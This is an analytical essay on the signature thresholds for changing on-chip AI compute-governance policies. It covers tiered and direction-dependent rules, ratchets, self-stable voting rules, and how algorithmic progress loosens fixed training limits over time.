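A chip can require different numbers of signatures for a licence, an extension and a new training limit, because the guarantee processor counts signatures in ordinary software. The parties therefore don't have to choose one threshold for every change.

### Three tiers

A tiered rule sets a separate threshold for each kind of change. Changing the agreement's purposes or its list of approvers would require the most signatures, changing numerical limits would require fewer, and repairing security flaws would require the fewest. With five approvers, the thresholds might be five, four and three.

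The case for tiers is that Buchanan and Tullock's two costs vary with the kind of decision. An approver that loses a vote on the limit can try again next year, but one that loses a vote on membership may keep losing, because the new members could outvote it on everything else. A genuine repair only restores a rule that all the parties had already accepted. Delay matters most for repairs, because anyone who knows about a flaw can exploit it until the chips load the repair, whereas the parties can usually wait a year to rewrite a statement of purpose.

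Unanimity is an especially bad rule for repairs. If one approver has found a way to make its chips undercount operations, it has the most to lose from a repair, and under a 5-of-5 rule it could withhold its signature while asking for more tests.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already has two tiers, although the United States and China can each block a change in either. An amendment to the articles needs both governments' agreement. A technical change by the agreement's expert body seems to stand unless one of them vetoes it. If neither government responded, the technical change would take effect and the amendment would not. Tiers can therefore differ in what happens when governments don't respond, as well as in how many must approve.

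### Who decides which tier a change belongs in

The main objection to tiers is that the parties would fight over how to classify a change instead of whether to make it. Raising a training limit, for example, only changes a number, but Finke points out that raising it far enough would amount to ending the agreement.

A technical definition, such as the ratio between 8-bit and 32-bit operations, can also hide a change to the limit. Scher and colleagues count a run's operations both as they are and converted to 16-bit equivalents, and use the higher total. If the parties used only the converted total and counted an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, developers who train with 8-bit arithmetic could perform twice as many operations under the same limit. The draft also lets the expert body exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, so a series of exemptions could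 loosen the limit without changing the number.

The rule for classifying changes has to be as demanding as the strictest tier. If any three of the five approvers could label a change a repair, and a repair needed three signatures, any three could change anything. But if all five had to agree on the label, one approver could push every proposal into the strictest tier by disputing its label, and the agreement would in effect require unanimity.

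The chips could do some of the classifying. Petrie and Aarne's range check works for a numerical limit, as long as its bounds do not move with the current limit. If they did, a coalition able to cut the limit tenfold at a time could cut it a thousandfold in three steps. Repairs, which the parties most want to speed up, are much harder to classify, because a repair replaces code and a chip has no general way to check whether new code only fixes a flaw or also adds a restriction.

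A technical panel could certify repairs instead. If the chips required the panel's signature as well as three approvers' signatures, the panel could not change anything alone, and the approvers could not disguise a new restriction as a repair without its help. The panel could still delay a repair, and the parties would have to trust it. They might trust it more to certify repairs than to judge whether a limit is too high, because engineers from rival states can read the same code and test what it does.

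Another option is to let three approvers install a repair immediately but have it lapse after 60 days unless all five confirm it. This would limit the harm from a false repair, but a state that had been exploiting the flaw could bring it back by refusing to confirm.

### Thresholds that depend on direction

A rule that requires more signatures to loosen a limit than to tighten it protects states that trail in AI, and over several votes it pushes the limit tighter. The reverse rule protects the leading state and pushes the limit looser.

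In the earlier example, five states prefer limits of 10²³, 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and the current limit is 10²⁶. Any three can tighten it, but loosening it takes all five. As before, the strictest state could propose a limit just above 10²⁴ and get three signatures. If three signatures were also enough to loosen the limit, the state that wants 10²⁵ and the two laxer ones could later raise it to 10²⁵. Because all five must sign, the strictest state can block that increase indefinitely.

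A far-sighted state that was unsure whether an alarming test result would hold up might refuse to sign any cut that it could not later undo, so a rule meant to make tightening easy could make it rarer. The parties could reduce this problem by letting three states make a cut that expires after a year unless four or five confirm it. The 30-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft works similarly, but its wording covers increases as well as cuts, and a 30-day increase could be long enough for a developer to finish a large training run.

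Finke considers deciding in advance what evidence would justify loosening. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently and see the council's verdict as a loss of sovereignty. A condition also gives people a reason to manipulate it. If the limit could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep it low could cause one. Finke recommends a fixed period of five years, during which a new organisation would draft the conditions for loosening. The parties would then have to accept those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke also suggests that approval by a designated group of parties might be enough, which would again raise the question of who holds a veto.

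### Ratchets and rules about future rules

Aarne and Petrie describe an extreme version of a direction-dependent rule, which they call a ratchet, under which the on-chip policy could only become more permissive. This would require almost no engineering. If policies never expired and chip owners could choose whether to install a new one, they would install only those that gave them more freedom.

A ratchet that allows the rules to be loosened but not tightened protects chip owners and any state that fears others will tighten the rules against it. They would not have to worry that a later policy might make their chips report to a foreign authority. The ratchet does not protect a state that accepted a limit because the leading state was bound by it too, since the limit can still be raised.

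Under a ratchet, the parties could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, or force owners to repair a flaw in the original software. Aarne and Petrie therefore think a ratchet makes sense mainly for an agreement that starts out very strict. They imagine a major incident that convinces governments that advanced AI is dangerous but leaves them unsure how dangerous. The parties pause frontier research, ban every workload above a moderate size, and then add exceptions for those they come to consider safe. The restricted chips go first to data centres that run only approved models, and research gradually moves onto those chips.

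A partial way to add controls later would be to have research chips with a newer policy send advanced models only to chips that can prove they have that policy too. An owner who declined the update would keep the old freedoms but lose access to the new models.

Aarne and Petrie concede that better algorithms could eventually make computations below the original threshold dangerous, but they reply that older chips without the device will cause the same problem anyway. This reply seems inadequate, because old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, while a threshold that can never be lowered would apply to all the new ones.

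A policy could also restrict the content of later policies. This would protect parties without a veto, including states whose signatures the chips do not require, because they would know the worst that a future majority could do to them. Aarne and Petrie think such restrictions could make majority rules more acceptable but would be technically difficult to build. They doubt that anyone could word the restrictions precisely enough, as they do with the ban on unfair updates.

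A cap on the electricity a chip may use per operation names no country, but it would shut down the chips of a state whose factories make less efficient ones. The guarantee processor could not detect this, because the file doesn't show who owns which chips or what they are used for. Banning every rule with unequal effects would not work either, because almost any training limit affects the leading state most.

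Narrower guarantees are easier to write. The policy could fix permanent bounds on a number, or always allow small-scale computation, as the baseline ruleset would. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that once certain authorities have approved a workload, such as running a model they have confirmed to be safe, no later policy could withdraw that approval. This would protect the businesses that rely on the model, but if the authorities had approved it by mistake, the chips would go on running it.

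### Changing the signature rule itself

None of these protections is stronger than the rule for changing it. Until 2000, California required a two-thirds majority to pass certain school bonds, but voters could change that requirement by a simple majority. That year they lowered it to 55% by passing Proposition 39 with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a bond under either threshold.

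In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2004), the economists Barbera and Jackson study which voting rules would survive if members used them to vote on a replacement. They call a k-of-n rule self-stable if no other threshold has the support of k or more members.

In their model, members choose the threshold before they know which proposals will come up. Each member knows only how likely it and the others are to support a change, and it wants the threshold most likely to produce the outcome it prefers. If the same threshold applies to ordinary proposals and to the rule itself, members can't pass a failing proposal by lowering the threshold first, because any group large enough to lower it could already pass the proposal.

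Suppose two leading AI states each support a proposed cut in the training limit with probability 0.2, and three other states each support it with probability 0.8. The table gives each state's chance of getting the outcome it wants, either passing a cut it supports or blocking one it opposes.

| Rule | Each leading state | Each other state |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 51% | 76% |
| 4-of-5 | 84% | 39% |
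| 5-of-5 | 82% | 22% |

The table leaves out thresholds below a majority. The parties would have to rule these out because they would let two groups authorise conflicting policies. Otherwise the three other states would replace 3-of-5 with 2-of-5, which would raise their chance of getting their way to 83%. With low thresholds ruled out, 3-of-5 is self-stable because only the two leading states would prefer another threshold. A 4-of-5 rule is also self-stable because only three states want to lower it and they need a fourth. Whichever of these rules the parties start with is likely to last, so they have a strong reason to bargain hard over it. But if three signatures were enough to change the threshold, the three other states would lower a 4-of-5 rule to 3-of-5, much as California's voters lowered the threshold for school bonds.

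Unanimity is not self-stable here, because all five states do better under a 4-of-5 rule, although the leading states gain only slightly. This result depends on Barbera and Jackson's simplifying assumption that a member cares as much about passing a change it likes as about blocking one it dislikes. If the leading states care roughly 1.2 times as much about blocking, they prefer unanimity and will refuse to give it up. For the United States and China, the ratio is probably much higher.

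For some groups, no rule is self-stable. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three support a change with probability 1/2 and prefer a threshold of two votes, one supports it with probability 3/8 and prefers three votes, and one supports it with probability 3/16 and prefers four.

- Under a threshold of two, the last two voters can raise it to three.
- Under three, the first three voters can lower it to two.
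- Under four, the first four voters can lower it to three.
- Under one or five, everyone wants a different threshold.

The group would keep changing its rule. However, the first three voters gain almost nothing by lowering the threshold from three to two, which improves their chance of getting their way by only 0.2 percentage points. If the group rules out thresholds below a majority, a threshold of three becomes self-stable and the problem disappears.

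Barbera and Jackson prove that a simple majority for ordinary decisions, combined with unanimity for changing the threshold, always survives, whatever the members' probabilities. It survives because some member will always oppose any proposal to raise or lower the threshold. For five approvers, this means three signatures to change a limit and five to change the threshold. The result shows that the arrangement would last, but not that states would accept it or that it would produce good limits.

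The model also assumes equal votes and a fixed membership, so it does not cover adding or removing an approver. If the chips store the threshold as the number five and the parties add a sixth key without changing that number, unanimity becomes 5-of-6 and the original five approvers lose their vetoes. A proposal to admit an approver therefore has to specify the new threshold.

The rule for removing an approver is harder to set. If four approvers can delete the fifth's key, no veto is secure, but if the fifth has to sign, a state that cheats can block its own expulsion.

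### Five approvers and four proposals

For example, an agreement might have five approvers and a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. State A leads in AI, B is close behind, and C, D and E do little frontier development. Under the tiered rule, raising the limit or adding an approver takes five signatures, lowering the limit takes four, and repairing a flaw takes three.

| Proposal | Who refuses to sign | Unanimity | 4-of-5 | Tiered rule |
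|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP | A | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Raise the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP | E | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Repair a flaw in how chips count operations | B and D | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Add a sixth approver | B | Fails | Passes | Fails |

A opposes the cut because it would lose its lead. E opposes the increase because it relies on the limit to restrain the others. B has been secretly using the flaw, and D's engineers have not finished checking the repair. B opposes the sixth approver because it expects the newcomer to vote with A.

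Unanimity blocks all four proposals, including the repair, which only a cheating state has a reason to oppose. The 4-of-5 rule passes every proposal except the repair, which fails because B opposes it and D is too cautious to support it. If the threshold stayed at four after the newcomer joined, B would need two allies to block a change instead of one.

The tiered rule does well here partly because the example assumes that the repair is genuine. If A, C and E had hidden a restriction on B's chips in the repair, their three signatures would still have been enough to approve it. B could partly protect itself by inspecting the code before loading it, but only until its current policy expired. A tiered rule with a low threshold for repairs therefore needs open code and enough time to check it.

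The rule also lets four states cut the limit over the leader's objection. A would probably have refused to join on those terms, and B would have worried about being next. If A and B each held a veto over the limit, the cut would fail, and the tiered rule would differ from unanimity only in allowing the repair. That may be the most the United States and China would accept. It would still be worth having, because an agreement whose flaws the parties cannot repair would not restrain anyone for long.

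### What a delay costs

When a proposed cut fails, the limit on the chip stays the same but becomes looser in effect as software improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If that requirement falls by a factor of r every year, a fixed limit will after t years allow models that would originally have needed rᵗ times the limit. The table shows how much a fixed limit loosens over six months and over 27 months, about the time the Kigali Amendment took from adoption to entry into force.

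| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 6 months | After 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4-fold | 5-fold |
| 3 times | 1.7-fold | 12-fold |
| 6 times | 2.4-fold | 56-fold |
| 10 times | 3.2-fold | 180-fold |
| 60 times | 7.7-fold | 10,000-fold |

If training efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow models after 27 months as capable as those that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the start. A delay of that length would therefore cancel out more than a tenfold cut in the limit.

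Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well, but several estimates cluster around a threefold or fourfold gain a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares estimates from Epoch AI and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, with one based on the price of using models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold but uses threefold in its own calculation to be conservative.

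Other methods give much higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but describes the method as quite unreliable because there are few data. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds that the least compute any model has used to reach a given test score halves every two months. A commenter on its LessWrong copy objected that this result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute inefficiently. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* put the range of estimates at 3 to 60 times a year.

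The high estimate matters for a training limit because it indicates how soon developers under the limit could match a model once trained above it. But if the first model was trained inefficiently, much of the measured progress is a one-time saving, and projecting it over 27 months would be wrong. A rate of three to six is probably better for planning, with some allowance for a faster one.

A limit might also slow the progress that makes it outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose benefits depend on scale. If progress depends more on the growth of training runs than on the passage of time, capping them would slow it, and delay would do less harm than the table implies. This evidence rests partly on extrapolation, so the parties could not rely on it. Scher and colleagues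 propose that their expert body test models trained below the limit, which would show the parties how quickly the limit was loosening.

These figures support making limits easier to tighten than to loosen. Suppose the compute needed falls threefold a year and one holdout delays a change for a year. A limit that was three times too low will by then be about right, while one that was three times too high will be nine times too high. The length of the delay also depends on the approval threshold. In the earlier example of independent approvers voting once a year, a warranted change took about three years to pass on average under unanimity and just over one year under 3-of-5. At the same rate, a three-year delay effectively loosens the limit 27-fold, compared with threefold for a one-year delay.

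The parties could allow for delay by starting with a lower limit. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP partly as a buffer against better algorithms. If models became dangerous at 10²⁵ FLOP with today's methods, that tenfold buffer would last about 25 months if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, or about 15 months if it grew sixfold each year.

The parties could also sign a single policy under which the limit falls by two-thirds every year without another vote, as the Montreal Protocol set its reductions years ahead. A holdout could then delay only corrections to the schedule. If the true rate was sixfold a year, the limit would be about five times too loose after 27 months, instead of 56 times without the schedule. If the true rate was twofold, the limit would by then be 60% lower than the parties had intended, and those who wanted it higher would have to collect the signatures to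 raise it. The leading states would see the schedule as a series of cuts agreed in advance and would probably demand large concessions in return.

Lowering the limit on large clusters eventually stops being enough. Scher and colleagues would leave a group of chips unmonitored if it had no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after two years the same group could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. The parties would then have to extend the controls to smaller clusters, which are harder to find. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and no signature rule could restore them.
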